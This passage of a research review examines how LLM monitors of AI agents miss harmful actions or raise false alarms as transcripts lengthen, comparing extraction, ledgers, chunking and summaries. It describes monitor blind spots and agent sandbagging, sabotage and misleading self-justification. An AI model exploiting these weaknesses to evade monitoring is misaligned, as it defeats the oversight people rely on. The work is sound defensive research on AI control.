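A test by Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, comes closer to detecting inconsistencies because the monitor has to compare two statements. An AI assistant that serves several customers states one customer's delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the address belongs to another customer. If both addresses look plausible, the monitor can't tell from one transcript. It can tell from a second run in which the other customer's data is changed, because if the stated address changes too, it came from the wrong customer.

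Xu gave language models either one run or two, with and without an explicit rule for comparing them. In a further condition, the models had only one run and had to imagine the second. The figures are average balanced accuracies, where 50% is chance. Nine models took the test with a single exchange, and seven took the one with longer sessions:

| What the monitor had | Single exchange | 16 turns |
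|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| One run and an imagined second | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Two runs, no rule | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Two runs and the rule | 90.0% | 86.3% |

With two runs, the average was ten points lower at 16 turns without the rule and four points lower with it. An explicit instruction about what to compare may therefore help more as a session gets longer, although the comparison is inexact because the sets of models were different.

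Xu then varied the sessions from 2 to 64 turns of tool calls and results, with the relevant value always stated in the middle. With two runs and the rule, five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points. They were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. The average across all seven models declined smoothly, which on its own would wrongly suggest a mild loss for every monitor.

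Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the two monitors missed leaks or raised false alarms. The sessions were also artificial, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old. Still, the rule specified exactly what to compare, so the two models' failures weren't due to an unclear target. Martin and Roger's monitors, by contrast, had only general categories to guide them in finding the harmful action.

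### A ceiling on what any monitor can detect

Xu also gives a formula for the best score that a monitor can reach from the text it receives. If *P*₀ is the distribution of clean transcripts and *P*₁ that of bad ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions of clean and bad transcripts assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. When TV is 0, even a perfect reader can only guess, which is why Xu's monitors stayed at 50% with a single run, whatever its length.

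Compressing transcripts can lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. This follows from the formula because a compressed transcript depends only on the original (and perhaps some random choices by the compressor), and no such processing can increase total variation distance. Suppose that clean and bad transcripts are originally always distinguishable, and that a compressor removes the decisive line from 20% of the bad ones, making those indistinguishable from clean ones. The ceiling falls from 100% to 90%. A monitor that scored 75% on the originals could still reach 85% on the compressed versions if it reads short texts better. Compression helps when the monitor gains more from easier reading than it loses from missing evidence.

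Monitors can score far below what is possible, even on very short transcripts. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program with a list of valid values scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, which raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Each session was a single exchange, so length did not cause the low scores. A vague prompt may also explain part of a monitor's poor performance on long transcripts.

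### How far published results can be trusted

Developers publish tests of their own monitors, but outsiders can rarely repeat them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an evaluation of the automated monitoring that reviews agents' work inside the company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access to the internal version, and examples withheld from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

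METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards such as monitoring, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This judgement covers one company, and readers cannot inspect the examples behind it. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. Martin and Roger say that tests on short transcripts are likely to overestimate performance. METR's judgement is another reason to think that a developer's published detection rates may be too favourable, though it does not show that long transcripts were the problem.

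Independent tests can be wrong too. In the first version of Xu's benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Two language models had certified that a single transcript could not reveal any of the leaks. Correcting the pattern overturned three of Xu's findings, including a claim that reasoning made monitors worse.

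The exact miss rates may also be out of date because they come from older models. Martin and Roger tested GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol on the longest MRCR inputs. Better retrieval could reduce misses considerably, although the improvement may be smaller when a monitor has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitors may therefore improve while the transcripts they read reveal less, and the miss rate depends on both.

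Newer evaluations also test more than whether a monitor flags a transcript. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can identify an agent's consequential decisions and locate the evidence a user would need to verify them. This would expose a monitor that flags a padded transcript because of something harmless in the padding. Martin and Roger count such a flag as a hit because they score only the monitor's true-or-false verdict.

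monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the models, and another is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Evaluators with that access could measure misses and false alarms at the lengths the company's own agents produce, using the monitor and prompt that the company actually runs.

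## How more material to review raises false alarms

When Martin and Roger added harmless work to coding transcripts, their monitors missed more harmful actions. In two other experiments from 2026 that also gave monitors more to check, hit rates stayed high but false alarms rose. In one of them, several monitors rejected every plan, good or bad.

### One planted error and five review lengths

Some monitors check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The operator then has to choose how many planned actions the monitor reviews in one call. Larger batches cost less, because each call repeats the instructions, and they might seem to help the monitor spot errors. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested whether they do:

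1. They took a correct plan for a task, such as exchanging an item in a customer's order, and picked one action in it that changes the database.
2. They replaced that action with a wrong one. Of the 200 wrong actions in the retail tasks, 100 got a detail wrong, such as the variant of the product, 60 made a change that nobody had requested, and 40 affected another customer's data. The researchers ran each one on a copy of the database to confirm that the software would accept it.
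3. They kept the correct plan as a clean twin, so the two versions formed a matched pair that differed in a single action.
4. They asked the monitor to review the last one, two, three, five or eight actions, always ending with the one they had replaced. The monitor judged the twins in separate calls and never saw them together.

Six models served as monitors in two settings: a retail help desk and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates. The table shows results for two of the monitors on the retail tasks.

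| Actions reviewed | Claude Opus 4.8: hits | False alarms | *J* | Llama-3.3-70B: hits | False alarms | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.953 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.258 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

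Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher hit rates with longer reviews, but their *J* fell to zero (from 0.858 for GPT-5.6 Sol) because they also rejected all the clean plans. All six monitors had their best *J* at one or two actions in both settings. Llama did better with two actions than with one because it often reported nonexistent faults in single actions. For instance, it rejected one correct exchange even though it listed the same items as requested and as proposed.

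The retail figures rest on only 31 clean plans, so Claude's false alarm rate of 3.2% represents one false alarm. The decline is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between neighbouring lengths mean little. *J* is also a safer measure than *d′* here, because the correction for extreme rates would assign a *d′* of about 0.65 to a monitor that rejects every plan.

### Lower sensitivity or a lower threshold

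A monitor that rejects more plans may have lost sensitivity, lowered its threshold, or both. To tell which, Han and colleagues also asked the monitors for a probability of error and calculated the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. On the retail tasks, Claude's AUC fell from 0.9995 at one action to 0.786 at eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.990 to 0.662. These monitors became worse at telling bad plans from clean ones, which a new threshold could not have fixed. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, gave Llama a *J* of only 0.205 at eight actions.

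In AppWorld, the threshold mattered more. Claude's AUC fell from 0.909 with one action to 0.865 with two, then stayed level up to eight. Its *J* at eight actions was 0.289, but a threshold fitted on other tasks would have raised it to 0.586.

Extra reasoning didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUC on the retail tasks fell by almost the same amount at its highest and lowest reasoning settings. With Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised *J* for single actions from 0.516 to 0.725, but at eight actions *J* was about 0.03 with or without it.

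### Shorter prompts with less evidence

Reviews that covered more actions had shorter prompts and gave the monitor less evidence. Every version of a plan listed the same actions. In a one-action review, the agent had already carried out every action before the last, so the prompt included their results. In an eight-action review, the agent had not yet carried out any of the last eight actions, so the prompt left out seven results that the one-action review included. The median prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens to 3,264.

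To separate these changes, the researchers gave Llama the missing results from a recorded run of the correct plan. At eight actions, its false alarm rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and its hit rate from 97.0% to 78.0%, which raised *J* from 0.035 to 0.490. Many of the earlier hits had evidently come from rejecting almost everything. When the researchers instead added about 1,600 tokens of labelled filler, the false alarm rate stayed high at 96.8%, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the drop.

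Llama's stated reasons for rejecting clean plans changed in the same direction. Complaints of missing evidence or results rose from 26% of its false alarms in reviews of one or two actions to 59% in reviews of five or eight, and the rest alleged a wrong detail. For example, Llama rejected the same correct exchange in a two-action review and a five-action review. Its stated reason was that the item was not part of the request in the first, and that nobody had looked up the order yet in the second.

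Restoring results helped less in AppWorld, where *J* at eight actions rose from 0.185 to 0.349. But 44% of the results there were empty, so the researchers had less to restore.

This matters for compression because tool results are often the bulkiest part of a transcript and an obvious thing to cut. In the file-server example, a monitor without the search results could miss the deletion from /archive, or it could start objecting to legitimate deletions it can't verify. The comparison is imperfect because a compressed transcript describes actions that have already run, so a monitor might assume the cut results were unremarkable, though no one has tested this.

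Predicted results are a poor substitute for real ones. When a smaller model predicted the missing results, Llama's *J* in five-action reviews rose from 0.108 to 0.299, compared with 0.450 for the real results. In eight-action reviews, the predictions worked no better than meaningless text of the same length, and *J* was 0.082 for both. The predictions matched 27% of the real values in five-action reviews and 6.5% in eight-action ones. A summary that fills gaps with plausible results could fail in the same way.

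### How many of the rejections are mistakes

The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. It told the monitor to reject an action only for a specific fault, never because it was uncertain or the plan looked unfinished. But it also told the monitor to stop at any action whose details depend on a result that doesn't exist yet, and to check that every identifier used in a database change appears in an actual result. A monitor that follows those rules will stop many correct plans once the results are gone.

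Han and colleagues checked this by looking at 12 clean eight-action plans in which the details of all the earlier actions were available. Llama still rejected 11 of them. However, the check left out the final change, and the rule about identifiers applies to that action too. So the earlier actions don't explain the rejections, but the monitor may still have been following its instructions.

Letting the monitor defer didn't solve the problem. Llama deferred on 61% of the clean eight-action plans and 38% of the bad ones, almost always because a result was missing. Among the plans it did decide, *J* fell from 0.623 at two actions to 0.177 at eight. The operator would get fewer false alarms but would have to deal with many undecided plans.

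Adding four worked examples to the prompt, two accepted and two rejected, cut Llama's false alarm rate at eight actions from 92.3% to 38.5% and its hit rate from 96.9% to 78.6%. *J* rose from 0.045 to 0.402, but the researchers attribute this to a more lenient threshold, not better judgment. Filler of the same length changed nothing, and the two rejected examples alone also made the monitor reject less. The results fit their explanation, since the two pairs of hit and false alarm rates lie on a line with a slope of about 0.6, within the range Cacioli found for single models at different thresholds.

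Qwen2.5-14B still rejected nearly everything at eight actions after training on reviews of one or two actions (*J* = 0.040), but after training on all five lengths it reached a *J* of 0.625 on new tasks, with the results still missing from the prompts. Missing results made the task harder for untrained monitors, but the shorter prompts must still have contained enough information to separate many of the bad plans from the clean ones, unless the model learned to recognise how the researchers' program plants errors.

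The false alarm rates also look less extreme on plans that an AI agent wrote itself. When Llama reviewed correct drafts by another model, it rejected 9% with one action to review, 29% with three and 28% with eight, compared with 93.5% in the main test. The rate still roughly tripled between one action and three, but then levelled off. For these drafts, the longer reviews covered actions further ahead and didn't remove results from the history.

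### Longer accounts of the same recommendation

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues left the evidence unchanged and varied only the account that an AI assistant gave of its work. Each of their 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. The monitor saw the candidates, some real customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or violated exactly one. The accompanying account had four levels:

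- no account at all
- a summary in four steps
- a walkthrough that declares each criterion satisfied
- the same walkthrough with an extra claim to have rechecked one criterion, which is false when the recommendation is wrong

Five models made 4,551 usable judgments. Hit rates hardly moved, and in 98% of the hits the monitor named the criterion that the restaurant actually violated, so it wasn't just rejecting at random. False alarms rose by very different amounts:

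| Monitor | No account | Longest account | No account, labelled reviews | Longest account, labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the false alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, but neither trend was statistically significant. The two models share a developer and probably differ from the other three in size and training, so we can't tell from this experiment why their rates were steadier. The results also don't show that Claude models are steady in general, since Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every clean eight-action plan in the retail tasks.

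These errors were easy to catch because the monitors could always see the disconfirming review. In the published example, the list of candidates also gives the overpriced restaurant's price level. The experiment therefore shows that a confident account doesn't make these monitors ignore visible evidence, but it can't show whether a long account would hide a subtle error.

Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant's claims of having verified its work caused the false alarms, not the length of the account. They point out that Qwen's rate was 98% with the walkthrough and 96% with the longer version. But a rate of 98% has little room to rise, and the longer version added only one step to the existing seven. They also note that labels changed the false alarm rate while the account stayed the same length. This shows that labels matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. Neutral text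 of the same length would have been a better control. A longer account also contains more claims to check.

### What a label on the evidence changes

In half of the judgments, each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. In the other half, the reviews had no labels, so the monitor could see, for example, a complaint about prices but not which restaurant it was about. Labels cut the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about two thirds.

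Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms (roughly 355 of 592) came with the explanation that the monitor couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, no such explanations were found. Adding labels might therefore have prevented all 355, but the total fell by only 250, to 342. Meanwhile, rejections because no review positively confirmed a criterion rose from about 65 to 164. Some monitors seem to have kept rejecting the same correct recommendations for a different reason.

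Omitting the label has an effect similar to compressing text by grouping facts by topic. A summary that lists "three deletions, one without approval" keeps the facts but doesn't show which file was deleted without approval. The label takes only a few tokens, so removing it shortens the text slightly without making it easier to judge. A monitor also has some reason to reject an unlabelled recommendation, because it can't confirm that the good reviews belong to the recommended restaurant.

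An operator could filter out false alarms by ignoring verdicts that the monitor is unsure of, but only with some models. Gemma's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's averages were nearly the same, at 94.4 and 94.9.

### Why some monitors reject and others miss

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and any of these differences could decide which kind of error increases.

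| | Han and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Martin and Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's job | Approve planned actions | Accept or reject a recommendation | Find harm in a finished session |
| Instructions that affect the threshold | Name a fault, but verify every database change | The assistant is sometimes wrong, so verify its claims | Wording adjusted until under 2% of clean transcripts are flagged |
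| Missing evidence | Results of waiting actions | Restaurant names, in half of the judgments | None removed |
| Length | About 3,300 to 4,900 tokens | A few reviews and a short account | Hundreds of thousands of tokens |
| What increased | False alarms | False alarms | Misses |

The same loss of sensitivity can raise either misses or false alarms, depending on the monitor's threshold. Suppose *d′* falls from 3.34 to 1.5. Misses rise from 10% to 71% if the false alarm rate is held at 2%, and false alarms rise by the same amount if the miss rate is held at 2%. Martin and Roger tuned their prompts to keep false alarms rare, so a decline in sensitivity had to appear mostly as misses. The retail monitors already caught most errors and had no such limit on false alarms.

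This explains only part of the difference. Sensitivity held steady in *Beyond Accuracy* and hardly changed after two actions in AppWorld, yet false alarms rose in both, so the extra material must have moved the threshold. Nobody has swapped prompts between Martin and Roger's experiment and the other two, so it is also untested whether the prompts caused the opposite results.

Instructions can matter this much. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model judged agents' runs under two prompts. When told to judge the outcome, it flagged 33% of clean runs and 45% of the "silent" faults, those that don't show in the agent's reply. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of these flags would be correct. When told to check every step, it flagged none of 100 clean runs and 77% of the silent faults, so more checking doesn't have to produce more false alarms.

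The type of decision may also matter. A monitor deciding whether to approve a plan tries to confirm its claims, so each additional claim is another it may fail to confirm. A monitor searching a finished session for harm can pass over any action that doesn't look wrong. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has compared the two decisions on the same transcripts. The subject matter is a less likely cause, because *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines agents that handle customers' transactions, much like the retail tasks, yet concentrates on defects that a language model judge misses.

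A monitor that checks more actions has more chances to raise a false alarm, but this can't be the main cause of the false alarms in the retail tasks. If Claude had a 3.2% chance of wrongly rejecting each action independently, it would reject 23% of clean eight-action plans, but it rejected all of them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors that read a chain of reasoning one step at a time and rejected the whole chain if they flagged any step. Their false alarm rates ranged from 3% for Claude Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average was about 35%, almost the same as when the monitors read the whole chain at once, while misses rose from 38% to 42%.

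Missing evidence is the best-supported cause of the false alarms in the retail tasks, because restoring the results removed most of those alarms. It also fits the contrast with Martin and Roger's study, where the padding included its results. But false alarms can rise without missing evidence. Yang and colleagues found in *Paranoid Monitors* that long clean transcripts could attract more suspicion than bad ones, even though the monitors saw the results.

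Length alone also doesn't determine whether a monitor will miss more problems or raise more false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model's score for catching rogue actions early fell from 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on records of 15 to 20. Late or missed detections can therefore increase long before a transcript reaches the length of a coding session. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found a sharp drop in accuracy above 32,000 tokens, but the models it tested mostly chose the better of two records, and that task can't separate misses from false alarms.

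A single monitor can miss real errors and raise false alarms on the same kind of input. Han and colleagues also planted errors in the middle of the eight-action retail plans. Qwen2.5-14B caught 24% of the errors in the fourth action and all of those in the last, but it also rejected every clean plan of that length. When it missed an error in the fourth action, it probably objected to a later action, after the faulty one would already have run. A tester who counted only rejections would have scored these misses as successes. Detection was also weak in the middle of Martin and Roger's transcripts.

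A compressed coding transcript may still contain hundreds of actions, as in Martin and Roger's test, but lack the results that the retail monitors needed. The most likely outcome is more misses if the prompt is tuned to keep false alarms rare, and more false alarms if it requires the monitor to confirm every action. Both predictions are untested.

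## Whether filtering or restructuring the transcript helps the monitor

If monitors make more errors when they have more to review, an operator could give them less. Selection keeps some passages word for word and leaves out the rest, which lowers the information load. Compression shortens the whole transcript, which keeps most of the load and raises the density. Here is an invented example:

| | Facts | Tokens | Facts per 1,000 tokens |
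|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 2,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Selection of one tenth | 200 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Compression to half, losing 5% of the facts | 1,900 | 50,000 | 38 |

The tests of monitors described here mostly concern selection or splitting, so good results from them don't show that compression is safe. They compare three procedures:

| Procedure | What goes in | What the first stage returns | Where the verdict comes from | Where it fails |
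|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and evaluate | The whole transcript | Quoted passages | A second model that reads the task and the quotes | The quotes omit the evidence |
| Ledger | The whole transcript | A list of facts, usually with a pass or fail | A second model that reads only the list | The list makes a violation look harmless |
| Chunks | 20 messages at a time | A score for each chunk | The highest score | The evidence is spread over several chunks |

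### Extracting passages for a second model

Arike, Moreno and colleagues (2026) introduced extract-and-evaluate monitoring in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* A model called the extractor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and quotes passages relevant to whether the agent misbehaved. An evaluator then reads the quotes and a description of the agent's task and gives a suspicion score. The researchers compared this method with monitors that read only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

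Extract-and-evaluate showed its clearest gain on a set of single-step programming problems. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor and false alarms held at 1%, it caught 16.8 percentage points more bad transcripts than the next-best method. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator increased the gain to 31.5 points and took little extra compute, because the evaluator reads only the quotes.

The result was weaker in SHADE-Arena, where agents carry out longer personal-assistance tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best there when it read the full transcript. Extract-and-evaluate was the best method in the other seven of the eight combinations of monitor and test environment. Arike and colleagues use the term "less-is-more effect" for the advantage of giving monitors less information. The effect depends on what the operator leaves out, since monitors that saw only the actions did worst in five of the eight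 combinations and never did best.

The researchers think an agent's own justifications mislead a monitor that reads everything. Agents often wrote openly about the unauthorised part of their work, as if it were part of the job. The monitor then tended to assume that the user had asked for it, even though the user's instructions were also in its context. An evaluator given only a few quotes and the task description can spot the mismatch more easily. But in SHADE-Arena, the extractor itself often accepted the justification and didn't quote the most suspicious passages. The researchers based this explanation on reading transcripts afterwards and did not test it by removing only the justifications.

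If they are right, the benefit comes from removing misleading text, not from shortening the transcript. A compressor that condenses the agent's justifications without removing them would not provide that benefit.

More text from an agent doesn't necessarily make its misbehaviour easier to catch, either. When the misbehaviour was subtle, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 20.0% of bad runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 61.7% of those without it, even though the transcripts without it were about ten times shorter. The two sets of transcripts had different content, so this comparison doesn't test whether compressing a transcript helps.

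Arike and colleagues' transcripts were at most about 40,000 tokens long, and they did not yet recommend the method for practical use. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tried it on 1,037 bad transcripts that other researchers had made especially hard to detect. The transcripts came from system-administration work and contained none of the agent's reasoning. Six inexpensive models served as monitors, and another model sorted 200 of each monitor's failures by cause:

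| What went wrong | Share of 1,200 failures |
|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the harmful action | 52% |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 23% |
| It recognised the harm but gave too low a score | 23% |
| It found only part of the harm | 3% |

Giving the evaluator less to read can't fix the most common failure, because the extractor still has to find the harmful action in the full transcript. The monitors also accepted innocent explanations even when they saw none of the agent's reasoning, so leaving it out does not remove every misleading justification.

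Ben-Levi and colleagues then lengthened the transcript by inserting notes before each step. The notes linked the step to earlier ones involving the same file, reported warnings from security software, and compared the step's effects with what the task allowed. The AUC rose for all six monitors, by up to 0.21. With false alarms held at 5%, the hit rate rose for five monitors, and Qwen3.6-Flash reached 51.8%. Far fewer of the remaining failures were harmful actions that the monitor had not noticed at all.

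In the file-server example, a monitor would need the notes that link steps, because the deletion and line 140 of the search result concern the same file. But the experiment doesn't show how much the links contributed. In a smaller test, removing all the links lowered the hit rate from 51% to 43% for one monitor and from 43% to 32% for another, and left the third at 18%. Removing only some of them raised the hit rate in several cases.

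A better evaluator helped much more than a better extractor. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the AUC was 0.68. Using Qwen3.6-Flash as the extractor raised it to 0.71, and using it as the evaluator instead raised it to 0.79. Both versions included the notes, which already covered part of the extractor's job, so the extractor may matter more without them.

### Keeping a ledger of facts

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5, on transcripts of an agent that repays a user's debts to her friends. They added irrelevant searches of emails and files to produce transcripts in six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each bad transcript had a clean counterpart. The faults were inconsistencies of four kinds:

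- a payment to an address that nearly matches the right one
- a payment to the wrong person for the role that the user named
- several payments that are a violation only when added together
- a payment that breaks an explicit restriction

An ordinary monitor read everything and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap,

$$\Delta = \text{mean score of bad transcripts} - \text{mean score of clean transcripts}$$

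For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the scores for bad and clean transcripts fell to about 0 beyond 50,000 tokens. Monitors sometimes scored clean transcripts higher than bad ones beyond 30,000 tokens. Length doesn't explain all the failures, though, because the gap was small at every length for payments to the wrong person and for broken restrictions.

The ledger method uses two calls. In the first, a model reads the whole transcript and records the relevant facts in neutral language. In the second, a model reads only that record, the ledger, and gives the score. With this method, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of fault, even in the longest transcripts. All seven models improved on broken restrictions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little on the more complex faults.

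A gap of 1.5 is easier to interpret with the scoring instructions in mind. They tell the second model to give a 1 when the ledger says "pass" and a 4 or more when it says "fail". If it gave only 1s and 4s, the gap would be three times the informedness:

$$\Delta = (4 - 1)(H - F) = 3J$$

A gap of 1.5 would then mean a *J* of 0.5, for example a 75% hit rate and a 25% false alarm rate. That is a large improvement on 0, but it would still leave an operator with many errors.

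Yang and colleagues attribute the ordinary monitor's failure to overload, but the model that writes the ledger reads the same long transcript, so length can't be the whole reason. The prompts also differed. The ordinary monitor was told to look for anything concerning, and that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. The ledger prompts specified what to check, such as whether the recipient matched the user's instruction, and for three of the four kinds of fault they required a pass or fail verdict. Xu found a similar benefit from telling monitors what to check in sessions with only one exchange, where there was no long text to overload them. Nobody has given the ordinary monitor the specific questions in the ledger prompts, so the benefit of using two stages is unknown.

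A ledger can remove the evidence of the remaining kind of fault, in which several payments together break a rule. The first model only listed and counted the payments, without giving a verdict, and the second model sometimes did not flag them. The ledger had fields for each payment's recipient and amount but none for the rule the payments broke, so it could contain only one side of the inconsistency.

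Neutral language did solve another problem, which was that ordinary monitors often refused to review transcripts with this kind of fault. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of longer ones.

### Splitting the transcript into chunks

Splitting a transcript into chunks gives the monitor less to read in each call, and nobody has to choose which parts matter. A small 2026 experiment tested this on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from METR's MALT dataset. Of these, 293 were clean, and the rest showed sandbagging (an agent deliberately doing worse than it could) or related behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript both whole and in chunks of 20 consecutive messages. For the chunked method, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score.

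| Type of behaviour | Effect of chunking |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the task | Caught about 93% of the cases missed by the whole-transcript monitor |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | Caught about 86% of them |
| Refusing | Caught about 45% of them |
| Sabotaging the task | Small gain |
| Unusual reasoning about the task | Neither method caught any of the 53 cases |
| Giving up | Neither method caught any of the 17 cases |

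Each chunk gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, but in this test the chunked monitor raised none on the 293 clean transcripts.

The experimenters suspect that chunking helped most where the misbehaviour was concentrated in a few messages, though they did not measure this. In the two categories where both methods failed, GPT-4.1 mini gave scores near 0 either way, probably because it had trouble recognising the behaviour rather than finding it in a long text.

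Research on language models in general suggests when chunking should work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express a chunked system's score, as a share of the ideal score, as a product of three factors:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{combination}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The task factor is below 1 if the answer depends on relations between chunks that the separate results don't capture. The combination factor measures how well the system merges the results, and the model factor measures how accurately it reads each chunk. Shorter chunks can improve the model factor but tend to lower the task factor. If the task factor is 0.5, the system can reach at most half of the ideal score, however well it reads each chunk.

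In texts of 128,000 tokens, chunking helped with answering questions, summarising, and finding numbers of a given rank in a long list. It made little difference to looking up a single value, and it failed at identifying a character in a dialogue, which required clues from the whole text. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens helped inconsistently, and usually only a little.

An intermediate chunk size may work best. *Traj-CoA* (2025), which predicts lung cancer from medical records, read 80,000 tokens of records in chunks of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and did best with chunks of 8,000. The best size for a monitor could be quite different, because it depends on how far apart the relevant statements are.

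### Summaries and structured records

Summaries come closer to compression than the other methods do, and in one test they helped a monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer through many small actions, which often reveal little individually. Summarising these actions in layers increased the share of harmful tasks that the monitor detected, with a larger increase for Claude Sonnet 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the study's measure doesn't count false alarms, so the summaries may only have made the monitors more likely to flag tasks in general.

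A summary can also remove the decisive detail by design. *Hodoscope* (2026), a monitoring tool, reduces each action to two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why. Its default prompt forbids summarising the content of successful output. In the file-server example, the agent's search would become something like "Searched for large files" and "For finding space to free", and the summary would omit the line that places the ledger in /archive.

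An operator can also reorganise a transcript without deliberately leaving anything out. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 either raw logs or a structured record with labelled fields for actions, results and constraints. They also built a system in which a language model extracts individual facts and a logic program combines them. These are the average changes in accuracy over seven agents, compared with the raw logs:

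| Type of test | Structured record | Extracted facts and a logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | +5.4 points | +16.3 points |
| Users' constraints | +1.1 points | +8.6 points |
| Fabricated results | +8.5 points | +28.3 points |

The structured record helped least on the test of users' constraints, which is the test most like checking an agent against its instructions. In one example, a user wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the booking starts on 15 March. Zhou and colleagues say a model can identify each fact correctly and still not apply the condition that connects them. So a structured record can make the facts easy to find, but comparing them may be the harder part.

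One weakness of these results is that the correct answers came from a vote among three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. Another is that accuracy combines misses and false alarms in one number.

### When the two halves are far apart

Suppose the two halves of an inconsistency are *d* tokens apart, and an operator cuts the transcript at random into chunks of *L* tokens without overlap. The chance that both halves fall in the same chunk is

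$$P = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

If a transcript is split into chunks of 8,000 tokens, the two halves of an inconsistency have a 75% chance of landing in the same chunk when they are 2,000 tokens apart, and no chance when they are 20,000 apart. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens guarantees only that halves within about 1,000 tokens of each other stay together. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a more careful method that never cuts between an action and its result and carries a running memory from one chunk to the next. The cutting rule keeps neighbouring lines together, but the monitor can compare distant lines only if the memory retains the relevant details from the earlier one.

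Copying the operator's rules into every chunk would give the monitor one of the two conflicting pieces in many inconsistencies, but in the file-server example the monitor would still need to see line 140.

Extraction can bring distant lines together only if the extractor selects all of them. If it had an independent 90% chance of keeping each of the three lines needed in the example, it would keep all three 73% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because line 140 is one of 212 file locations and looks important only to a model that has already connected it with the rule and the deletion. The extractor therefore has to do most of the detection itself while reading the full transcript.

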